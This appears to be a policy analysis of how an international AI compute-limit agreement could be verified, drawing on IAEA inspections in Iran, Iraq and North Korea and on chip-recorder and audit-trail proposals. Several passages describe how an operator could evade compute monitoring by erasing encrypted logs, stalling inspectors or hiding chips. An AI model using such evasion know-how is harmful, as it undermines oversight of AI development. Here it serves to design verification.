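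Inspectors lost much more access in June 2025, at first because of the Israeli and American attacks. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its staff for their safety. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo that September set out how inspections would resume, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November, the IAEA's Board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

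The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped work a second time. Since then it has reported inspections only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September. Iran has 22 declared facilities, and the June report lists 13 as undamaged by the 2025 attacks.

The greatest concern is Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapon grade. The IAEA puts the stock at 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the stock probably survived the 2025 strikes.

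Inspectors should check such material every month, but as of November 2026 they had not seen Iran's for 17 months. The IAEA cannot say how much remains or where it is. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of it. The agency asked to look inside, and Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack. The agency had already warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that no material had been diverted.

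In its latest explanation, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, and complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Western governments call this stonewalling and, as Murphy reports, cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

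Iran's fear of attack is reasonable, since a report on where the uranium is could help someone bomb it. But a state that had moved the uranium to a secret plant would give the same explanation, and Iran began restricting inspectors four years before the attacks. Outsiders can't tell from the refusal alone which motive is real. Iran may also withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which members of its parliament were debating in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

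### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea took the last steps in three weeks. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it had frozen its plutonium work at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed to watch the reactor, the reprocessing plant and about 8,000 used fuel rods. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and stopped deliveries of fuel oil. On 21 December, North Korea began breaking seals and disabling cameras, and ten days later the last inspectors left on its orders.

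On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one more day was enough because it had already given notice in 1993, during the special inspection dispute, and had suspended that withdrawal a day before it took effect. Other members never agreed on whether the 2003 withdrawal was valid.

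Because of the seals and cameras, the IAEA knew almost at once that the freeze was over. But no government stopped North Korea from reprocessing the rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs, or from testing its first bomb in 2006.

A country could use monitored chips in the same way after leaving an AI agreement. During a three-month notice period, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete about a third of a 10²⁷ FLOP training run. A country with a million H100s could finish the run in a month. The parties should therefore keep monitoring in force throughout the notice period and shut down the largest clusters as soon as any party gives notice. Neither rule would stop a government from expelling the inspectors and using the chips, but the government would have to break the agreement openly first.

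### What a delay buys

Iraq needed days and a hundred vehicles to move its enrichment equipment. Burning papers took less time but still produced smoke and ash that inspectors could film. A week's delay mattered in Iran before the 2025 attacks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) calculated that Iran could turn part of its 60 percent enriched uranium into enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in a week or less. The IAEA might not notice promptly if Iran delayed inspectors.

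A data centre operator can stop a job and erase its records in minutes, and none of this could be photographed from outside. The trained model is also easy to remove. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A delay therefore threatens a compute limit by giving the operator time to destroy evidence and by allowing a forbidden run to continue. How much of the run the operator can complete during the delay depends on the limit and the size of the site. The table shows how long a site would need to do a tenth of a forbidden run unobserved, again with H100s at 40 percent of their top speed.

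| H100-equivalents | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 8 years |

These figures can be compared with deadlines in existing treaties. The Additional Protocol usually gives a state 24 hours' notice. Under the INF Treaty, the host had to bring inspectors to a site within nine hours of their naming it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection team can take five days to get into a site, including 12 hours' notice and up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country.

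Any of these deadlines would be short enough to interrupt a run if the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP. Even in five days, a site with 100,000 H100s would do less than 2 percent of the computation needed to reach that limit. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site could finish a forbidden run in seven hours, before inspectors arrived under the INF Treaty's rule. None of the deadlines is short enough to protect the evidence, so it has to be beyond the operator's reach before any dispute begins.

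### Keeping evidence that a locked gate can't destroy

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections of data centres as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring as the main check, using sources such as power-grid data, with inspectors sent when something looks wrong.

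Continuous monitoring needs records that the operator cannot secretly change. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests audit trails that are hard to falsify, possibly using cryptography. One way to build them is with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file.

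*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes how this could work. The operator keeps the full records of its computing and sends the verifier only signed hashes. Later, the verifier picks some records at random, and the operator must submit them to a secure system for checking. If the operator has altered a record, it will no longer match its signed hash. A fairly small sample is enough to catch widespread cheating. If 1 percent of the records were false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

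An operator could still hash a false record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing this risk by fitting devices to every data cable between the cluster and the outside world and having those devices calculate the hashes. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) adds a second check, in which each side would repeat some of the declared work on computers it trusts and the two sides would compare the results. Both proposals still need working equipment, and neither would reveal anything about chips at an undeclared site.

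Such a system also needs a rule for missing records. Iraq blamed rioters for the loss of its hospital paperwork, and an operator could blame a failed disk. An operator that cannot produce a record matching its hash should fail the check, whatever the reason. Honest operators could protect themselves by keeping several copies.

### Treating refusal as evidence

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, and also make the refusal a breach. The IAEA's Board has treated a failure to cooperate as a breach, without having to show that Iran was building a bomb. In June 2025, the day before the Israeli attacks began, it found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities.

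Presuming a violation when a state refuses inspection is risky. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years after it had destroyed its banned weapons, as investigators learned after the 2003 invasion. A refusal is still evidence of a violation, because a state with something to hide has more reason to refuse. But the evidence is weaker if innocent states would often refuse too, and a state under threat of attack has reason to refuse even if it is complying.

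The agreement could attach a fixed, reversible consequence to refusal, so that no one would have to settle the motive. Baker and colleagues list a temporary pause of computing clusters among the possible responses to ambiguous evidence. If inspectors were not inside by the deadline, the site would have to shut down until they were. The pause would remove the benefit of stalling, and an innocent owner could end it by letting the inspectors in. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, a day's pause would cost the owner of 100,000 chips about $4.8 million.

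If a government ignored the order to pause, outsiders could often tell, because satellites can show whether the fans in a large site's cooling towers are turning. Other parties would then be responding to a visible breach instead of an argument about paperwork.

Small gaps in monitoring also need a rule, because devices fail and an operator could exploit that by arranging many short failures. Inspectors could add up the time each site spends unmonitored and work out the most computing it could have done in that time. Once that amount reached a set share of the limit, such as the tenth in the table, the operator would have to accept a visit.

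### What access would expose

The main objection to inspection is that it reveals secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI an argument that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival to judge whether the rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If every arrangement that reveals enough to judge compliance also reveals too much about those weaknesses, the two sides cannot reach a deal, even when both want one.

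Daley gives the example of the negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismograph readings could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

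Inspected states fear that inspections will be used for spying, as the United States used UNSCOM, and Iran's refusal to account for its uranium shows how bombing adds to that fear. A data centre holds other valuable secrets, including models, the methods behind them and customers' data. Disclosing its location may be less of an obstacle. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though this could help an attacker.

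Daley adds that better technology could make the problem worse, because AI tools that detect more violations in monitoring data would also extract more secrets from it. If the parties restricted the data in response, more uncertainty would remain, and domestic opponents of the deal could demand further access. Daley also doubts that a country would accept monitoring if it expected a lasting advantage from its lead in AI.

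### Showing inspectors less

Managed access is the established answer to this objection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. Logging off protects business secrets at a chemical plant without hiding the chemicals, but at a data centre it would hide what the inspectors had come to examine. An AI agreement would therefore need its own list of permitted protections.

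*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. They would not need to read the operator's files. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring exposes fewer unrelated secrets. Governments could adopt that rule for new sites now, before they agree on any limit.

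Checks on the computing itself could also reveal very little beyond their result. Baker and colleagues describe a hardware feature called Confidential Computing, which runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. The inspected side could read the program in advance and confirm that its only output was "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried this on a small scale, running confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could hack current versions of Confidential Computing. A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator prove a statement about a training run without revealing anything else, but the technique is still impractical for the largest runs.

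In theory, these methods protect commercial secrets fairly well. To check a compute limit, inspectors need only a few facts about each job, such as its size, and not the model or the data. The methods do less to ease military fears, because even a record of power use alone shows when a site is busy and when it has stopped. The parties could keep such records on site under joint seal and release them only if a check failed.

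### When nobody wants to make the accusation

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection is very hard to block, because it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request challenge inspections of a violator that a great power protects. Syria fits this explanation. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again. No member requested a challenge inspection, and in 2017 Syria's ally Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN inquiry that was identifying those responsible.

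Patronage can't be the whole explanation, because members have not challenged states without patrons either. A government that asks for an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, may be wrong, and may be challenged in return.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that an unusual reading in the monitoring data should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to accuse another. For compute, the trigger could be a power reading well above what the declared jobs need, or a monitoring device that has sent no data for too long. The parties would have to test the thresholds on ordinary data centres first, because a system that repeatedly sent out inspectors because of faulty meters would soon lose support.

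The United States and China are each strong enough to resist pressure from the other members without a patron. An automatic trigger could send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre, but it could not make either government admit them. For that, each government would have to expect to lose something it valued by refusing, most plausibly the other's continued compliance.

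## Looking for physical traces: what weapons leave behind and AI training does not

A government that delays inspectors gains time to clean a site, but some kinds of work are much harder to clean up after than others. Iran rebuilt a workshop, razed a research centre and scraped the ground of a storage yard before inspectors could take samples. The inspectors still found uranium at the workshop and the yard. An AI training run leaves no comparable residue on the walls or in the soil.

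### What a speck of uranium records

Inspectors collect dust by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths 10 cm square. Spectroscopy (2025) describes how the IAEA's laboratory screens these swipes, gives them codes and sends them to partner laboratories around the world. The partners either pick out single particles and measure their isotopes, or burn and dissolve the whole swipe to measure all its uranium and plutonium.

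According to the IAEA, the equipment can identify less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. A grain of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about five trillionths of a gram and contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, which is more than enough for measuring isotopes. Work with uranium gas or powder scatters such grains into cracks and ducts. Stephan Vogt, the head of the laboratory, compares a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where a speck of dust always remains after cleaning.

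A grain of uranium with more than the natural 0.7 percent uranium-235 has been enriched, and one with less is depleted uranium, a byproduct of enrichment. Uranium-236 is almost absent in nature, so its presence shows that the material has been in a reactor. The IAEA says particles can also reveal how a plant processed the uranium and how old the uranium is, much as americium revealed the age of North Korea's plutonium.

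In Iraq, the IAEA found uranium so depleted that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. Other samples showed that Iraq had secretly made very small quantities of plutonium.

Samples also have limits. A swipe is evidence only about the exact spot it touched, as a policy brief from FDD (2019), a hawkish Washington think tank, points out. Particles show how far a country enriched uranium but not how much it made. In January 2023, inspectors at Fordow found particles enriched to 83.7 percent, close to weapons grade. Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations", according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The particles alone could not show whether Iran had made a tiny amount or a stockpile.

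### Kalaye Electric: rebuilt before the samples

In February 2003, Iran admitted that it had made centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. It said it had never tested them with nuclear material and had developed its programme domestically from published information.

The IAEA gave two reasons for doubt that August in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Its centrifuge experts judged that nobody could have reached the level they saw at Natanz without testing machines on uranium gas. Inspectors had also found 1.9 kg of imported uranium gas missing from two small cylinders. Iran suggested that the missing gas had evaporated through leaking valves in a store that reached 55°C in summer.

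Inspectors first visited Kalaye in March, but Iran did not let them take samples until August. By then Iran had considerably altered the building, which it said it was converting from a storage facility into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the changes might make the sampling less accurate.

The laboratories nevertheless found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything in Iran's declared stock. The IAEA presented these results to Iran in September. On 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002. It had used the missing 1.9 kg in these tests, and officials had made up the story of the leaking valves, according to a November 2003 IAEA report with the same title.

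The particles alone would not have proved secret testing, because Iran said they were dust from imported centrifuge parts, and this was at least partly true. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) says that particles found in Iran in earlier years came from imported parts. But the Arms Control Association reported that Kalaye also had traces of 36 percent enriched uranium, which probably had another source. Iran's explanation also contradicted its claim that it had developed the programme at home, a claim it had already begun to abandon in August. The case against Iran was strong because the particles, the missing gas and the experts' judgement all pointed to secret testing.

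Sampling can support an innocent explanation too. In the same year, inspectors found depleted uranium at two Tehran facilities where Iran had declared none. Iran suggested that some of it might have come from shielded containers made abroad. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from the countries concerned and concluded that this was possible.

### Lavizan-Shian: razed to the ground

Lavizan-Shian was a military research site in Tehran. The IAEA believes that in 2003 staff there drilled at least one disc of natural uranium metal into flakes and processed the flakes chemically at least twice. According to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the agency has since concluded that the work was for a neutron source, a component that starts the chain reaction in a bomb.

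Between August 2003 and May 2004, Iran removed all the buildings and much of the topsoil from a site. The Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of the demolition, and the IAEA cited them when it asked for access.

Inspectors went there on 28 June 2004. Albright and colleagues write that the clean-up had made sampling impossible, but Dawn's *Inspectors visit Iran's nuclear site* quotes the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, saying that day that the inspectors had taken samples. Diplomats later told Reuters that the samples showed no trace of nuclear material, according to Gulf News' *No sign of nuke work at suspect Iran site*. This result was consistent with Iran's denial, but inspectors would also expect it after Iran had carted away the soil. Iran would not let them examine the rubble.

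The case became active again in 2019, when the IAEA had photographs and other information about a uranium disc at a location it later identified as Lavizan-Shian. It looked for the disc at a declared laboratory that had produced similar ones and did not find it, but could not rule out that Iran had melted it down and added it to declared material. In January 2022 the agency stopped pursuing the matter, though it still believed that Iran had done undeclared work at Lavizan-Shian.

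Demolition can therefore defeat sampling if a state removes enough of the ground. But this clean-up was visible to satellites, and Iran could not remove the photographs and documents others had obtained.

### Turquzabad: emptied and scraped

Turquzabad is a district of Tehran where Iran stored shipping containers in an open yard. Some of the contents came from Varamin, a small secret plant that processed uranium ore between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of Varamin in 2004. Albright and colleagues report that Iran sorted the equipment by level of contamination and shipped it in 13 containers, five of which it considered essential. The yard held nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025).

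Iran began emptying the yard in the summer of 2018. That September, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly called it a secret nuclear warehouse. From early November, satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground. The Institute for Science and International Security (2019) found that they had also spread earth and rubble where the containers had stood, probably to make the yard look derelict. In January 2019, Iran told the IAEA that there had been no undeclared material or activity there.

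Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found many particles of processed natural uranium. In 2020, further analysis of the same samples revealed low-enriched particles containing uranium-236, and others that were slightly depleted. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) explains that Varamin could account for the natural uranium but not for the rest. Some of the contamination must therefore have come from elsewhere. The low-enriched and depleted particles resembled those from Iran's imported centrifuge parts.

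The swipes could not show where the uranium had gone. The IAEA believes some intact containers left the yard in 2018 for an unknown location. Iran says it dismantled all the containers at the yard, but it has not provided the information it promised about where the pieces went.

Telling Iran about the results also prompted another clean-up. Immediately afterwards, in July 2019, satellite images showed demolition at Marivan, a suspected weapons test site. In January 2020 Iran refused to let inspectors take samples there or at Varamin, and it allowed them to do so only that August. Inspectors still found particles of processed uranium at both sites, even though Iran had torn down Varamin 16 years earlier. If inspectors suspect that several sites are linked, they should sample all of them before revealing what they found at the first.

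Traces can last even longer. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog says finds uranium particles at Syria site* (2025) reported that the IAEA found uranium particles while investigating the suspected Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. The particles came from one of three suspected locations and were the product of chemical processing, according to the IAEA report quoted by Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet.

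But inspectors need access to find such traces. They have not visited any undeclared location in Iran since February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

### Gases, nerve agents and warheads

Other weapons work leaves different traces. Used reactor fuel contains krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when a reprocessing plant cuts up and dissolves the fuel. The gas is hard to filter out because it reacts with almost nothing, and half of it remains after almost 11 years. Sensors downwind can detect it without the host country's permission. But the wind dilutes it, and lawful reprocessing plants release the same gas.

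The nerve agent sarin breaks down quickly in damp soil, but its breakdown products can last for years. The first to form is highly specific to sarin. It slowly turns into a simpler acid that can also come from some flame retardants, so an older sample may be harder to interpret. In 1992, British chemists found sarin's breakdown products in samples from bomb craters at Birjinni, a Kurdish village that Iraqi aircraft had attacked four years earlier. Inspectors looking for secret production can test a chemical plant's drains, equipment and soil for the same substances.

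Radiation can also help inspectors identify an object they are not allowed to open. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, and the two looked the same in their launch canisters. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons that pass through the canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. Inspectors could measure this pattern to tell the missiles apart without seeing how the warheads worked.

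Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* to argue that AI has no comparable test. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, whereas no accepted method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Verifying a compute limit requires much less, because the verifier has to establish only how much computing somebody did. This is still difficult because computing leaves little physical evidence behind.

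### What a training run leaves behind

The chips remain after a training run, and finding thousands of them shows that somebody could train a large model. But an H100 used for a forbidden run shows no lasting physical change that would distinguish it from one used for lawful work. Its working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Nvidia's data-centre chips keep permanent counts of some memory errors, but nobody could reconstruct a training run from those counts.

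A run of 10²⁷ FLOP also uses a lot of electricity, roughly 700 gigawatt-hours at about a kilowatt per H100. That is as much as 65,000 American homes use in a year. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses only as much as 65 homes do in a year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests estimating a site's computing from its energy use, but cautions that rough measurements may reveal only large violations.

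Energy records are better for showing that a site stayed within a limit than for showing that it broke one. If a site with only H100s used 70 gigawatt-hours in a year, it could have done at most about a quarter of a 10²⁷ FLOP run, even with every chip at top speed. If it used 700 gigawatt-hours, it could have done the whole run or a year of lawful work. Inspectors would need to know which chips the site had before they could make these estimates.

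The heat from the chips is just as ambiguous. Infrared sensors can detect it from a distance, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes it as difficult to mask, though an operator might pump it into a large body of water. The building cools soon after the machines stop, but analysts can check old satellite images to see whether a large site was running.

The heavy traffic between the chips in a large run is a more specific sign, but it normally stays inside the building and stops when the run ends. A developer who spread the run over several sites would have to send some of that traffic over outside lines. An intelligence agency might then notice the regular exchanges, even if it could not decrypt them.

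Stored files would be the best evidence. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so that they don't lose weeks of work if a run breaks down. They also keep the code, the training data and logs of the training run. But if the disks are encrypted, destroying the key makes all of this unreadable in seconds. By contrast, Iran had to demolish buildings and haul away soil at Lavizan-Shian in view of satellites. A cheat might still overlook a backup or an engineer's private copy, so inspectors should look for those.

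That leaves the finished model, stored as a file of numbers called weights. It is the purpose of the whole project, so the cheat will want to keep a copy, though not necessarily on the site. Even if inspectors find the file, they may be unable to tell how much computing produced it. Engineers estimate the compute for a training run with a simple formula:

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

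A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in the file) needs about 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 170 billion tokens (pieces of text) and about 10²⁷ FLOP to train on 170 trillion, but the two files would be the same size. Inspectors could test what the model can do, but a developer with better methods can get the same ability from less computing. The isotopes in a uranium particle are a more reliable record of how it was made.

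| Activity and trace | Specific to forbidden work? | Lasts after the work stops? | Detectable from a distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment: uranium particles | Often, but imported parts can carry them | Many years | Rarely |
| Nerve-agent production: breakdown products | Yes, at first | Years | Rarely |
| AI training: chips | No | Yes, but with no record of the run | No |
| AI training: power | No | Only in meter or utility records | Roughly, at large sites |
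| AI training: heat | No | Only in archived images | Yes, at large sites |
| AI training: network traffic | Fairly | No | Not if it stays in the building |
| AI training: checkpoints and logs | Yes | Until somebody erases them | No |
| AI training: finished weights | Partly, since they don't record the compute | As long as somebody keeps a copy | No |

AI training produces all these traces, but none is as useful after a clean-up as a uranium particle. The traces that outsiders can detect, such as power use and heat, are the same for lawful computing. The most specific traces are files, which the operator can delete or take away. An inspector who arrived a month after a training run ended might find a data centre full of chips and no evidence of what they had been used for.

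Nuclear inspectors have to get into a site to detect particles, while large data centres are visible from space when they are running. AI training is therefore hardest to detect, relative to nuclear work, at small sites and after a run has finished.

### Making possession the violation

Iran had a duty to declare its nuclear material, so the undeclared uranium at Turquzabad was a breach whatever its purpose, and the IAEA did not have to establish what that purpose was.

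An AI agreement could apply the same principle to chips. If it required parties to declare every AI chip, inspectors who found a rack of them in an unlisted building would have proof of a violation, even if the owner had wiped every disk. They would not need to show that anybody had trained a forbidden model.

Chips would in some ways be better evidence than uranium particles. The IAEA had to compare isotopes from several countries to learn where the particles found in Iran came from, whereas an inspector who reads a chip's electronic identity could ask the manufacturer who bought it. The chip's owner also could not plausibly claim, as Iran did about the particles, that it had arrived as contamination on other equipment.

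But chips are also easier to remove completely. Once the owner had taken them away, inspectors would find empty racks, power cables and cooling pipes, which could have served any kind of data centre. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend relying mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain, and searching for secret data centres as a supplement.

### Creating evidence on purpose

If training leaves no lasting evidence by itself, engineers could design chips that record some. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a hash of the model they were training. Inspectors would read the hashes from a random sample of chips. The developer would then have to produce a training record that accounted for each hash, and verifiers could repeat parts of the training to check the record.

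Inspectors could check a small sample of chips if the limit was high. Suppose a country has declared five million H100s. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would occupy about 80,000 of them, or 1.6 percent. Inspectors who checked about 190 random chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one from the run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 80 chips, and inspectors would have to check almost 190,000 to have the same chance. Both figures assume that every chip in the run saved a snapshot and that the owner could not erase it.

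Later designs put the recorder outside the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and save copies of its memory, inside a case that would destroy the chip if anybody tampered with it. Inspectors could compare the copies with the work the owner had declared. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

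Baker and colleagues compare several such approaches. Features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the parties would have to trust the company that made it, and might have to replace chips that were not secure enough. External devices would be easier to add to existing hardware. These include network taps, which would record the data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which would measure quantities such as power use. Baker and colleagues think all of these methods have serious security problems that researchers must solve before the methods would work against a determined state.

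If they succeed, inspectors could have better evidence of a run at a declared data centre than nuclear inspectors get from a swipe sample. A reliable log would show when the run took place and roughly how large it was. But all these systems depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Uranium scatters particles even in a secret plant, whereas a recorder has to be installed and its owner has to let somebody read it. A state that hid chips from inspectors would leave the recorder off or keep the log secret.

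Chips that need permission to run would be a partial exception. The manufacturer could build each chip to stop working unless it regularly received a new signed code from the verifier. A chip in a secret building would stop when its last code expired, even if inspectors never found the building. This would work only as long as nobody bypassed the code requirement, and it would not affect the millions of chips that companies have already sold without it.

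## Estimating how long a program can stay hidden

Recorders and permits work only on chips that have them. For other chips, parties to an agreement would need to estimate how long a hidden project could escape detection. The time it took to detect eight programmes from the nuclear, biological and missile cases gives a rough guide.

### Eight programmes compared

| Programme | Start | First outside suspicion | Convincing evidence | Detection lag | What settled it |
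|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment | 1981–82 | Some years before 1991 | June–July 1991 | 9–10 years | War, a defector, inspectors |
| Iraq, biological weapons | 1974 or 1985 | By 1991 | April–August 1995 | 10–21 years | Trade records, then a defector |
| Iran, Natanz | 1987 (designs) or 2000–01 (construction) | Early 1990s | August 2002–February 2003 | 15–16 years, or 1–3 for the plant | Exiles or spies, then inspectors |
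| Iran, Fordow | 2002–07 | Before September 2009 | September 2009 | 2–7 years | Intelligence agencies |
| North Korea, enrichment | 1970s–2000 | By 2002 | November 2010 | 10 to more than 30 years | North Korea showed it to visitors |
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | 1971–74 | 1979–80 | October 1989 | 15–18 years | Defector |
| Soviet Union, Krasnoyarsk radar | 1979 | Mid-1983 | Mid-1983 to January 1984 | About 4 years | Satellites |
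| Khan network, sales | 1987 | Early 1990s | 2000–03 | 13–16 years | Spies, then a seized cargo |

Where the table gives two start dates or a range, the earlier date is usually when a government decided on the programme or bought its first designs, and the later one is when serious work or construction began. The date of convincing evidence is when at least one foreign government or inspectorate first had it, even if the public learned of it later.

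Many of the start dates come from the governments that cheated. When Iraq admitted to its biological programme in July 1995, it said the work had begun in April 1986. In August it moved the date back to 1985 and added an earlier attempt that began in 1974, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which does not confirm either account. Iraq said the institute behind the earlier attempt had achieved little and closed in 1978. But the timeline in the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* lists the construction of a more advanced building that year, and suggests that work on weapons for clandestine use may have continued until 1985. If so, the longer lag of 21 years, counted from 1974, is the fairer estimate.

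The start date of North Korea's enrichment program is even less certain. Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, guesses that work began in the 1970s or 1980s and sped up only with Khan's help in the 1990s. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that the work had begun about two years earlier. The Arms Control Association noted that a senior US official gave two different dates the following month, in television interviews on the same day. Iran said construction at Fordow started in 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images of work there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

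Outsiders found single sites much faster than whole programmes. They took between one and seven years to find the radar, Fordow and the Natanz plant, but nine years or more to find each whole programme. They learned of the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon 19 months after construction began, if North Korea told the truth about the start date, and only because North Korea chose to show it to them. Hecker had been inside the building in February 2008, when it still held equipment for making reactor fuel. A hidden data centre is a single site, but a government might have started collecting chips for it long before building it.

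### From suspicion to proof

In most of these cases, somebody suspected the truth years before anyone could prove it. American analysts linked the Sverdlovsk outbreak to a military laboratory in 1980, nine years before a defector described Biopreparat. Suspicions about Khan's sales took about a decade to confirm. The press speculated about Iraq for years before the Gulf War, but the IAEA recalls that no hard information was available.

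Suspicion can also fade while a programme continues. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that in October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with intelligence that included evidence of purchases for centrifuges. In 2007 an intelligence official, Joseph DeTrani, told the Senate that the United States had become less sure about North Korean enrichment, according to KPBS's *Questions Arise over 2002 CIA Report on N. Korea* (2007). Less than four years later, North Korea showed Hecker its centrifuge hall, which was far larger than he had expected. The hall showed that enrichment was further along than most analysts had thought, though it did not confirm every detail of the 2002 assessment.

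Some of the delay came from a lack of access. Once inspectors were in Iraq, they needed about two months to force an admission about enrichment, and in Iran, inspectors saw Natanz six months after its exposure. But even with the right to go anywhere in Iraq, UNSCOM took four years to get an admission about biological weapons.

### How often people were the source

Human sources were important in at least four of the eight cases, and probably in the Natanz case too. The United Nations divided UNSCOM's disarmament record into the periods before and after Hussein Kamel's departure from Iraq. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason the investigations began in Syria, North Korea and Iran. In the fourth country, Iraq, inspectors had special powers after the war.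 Baker also finds it plausible that American intelligence told the IAEA about Natanz before the exiles revealed the site publicly.

North Korea is the obvious case without a human source, and it has the longest possible lag. Donald Gregg, a former US ambassador to South Korea, called North Korea the "longest running intelligence failure" in American espionage. According to an article published by the CIA, he meant the failure to recruit people there.

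The pattern may be weaker than it looks, because intelligence agencies protect their sources. For example, outsiders do not know whether a spy or a satellite first led Western governments to Fordow.

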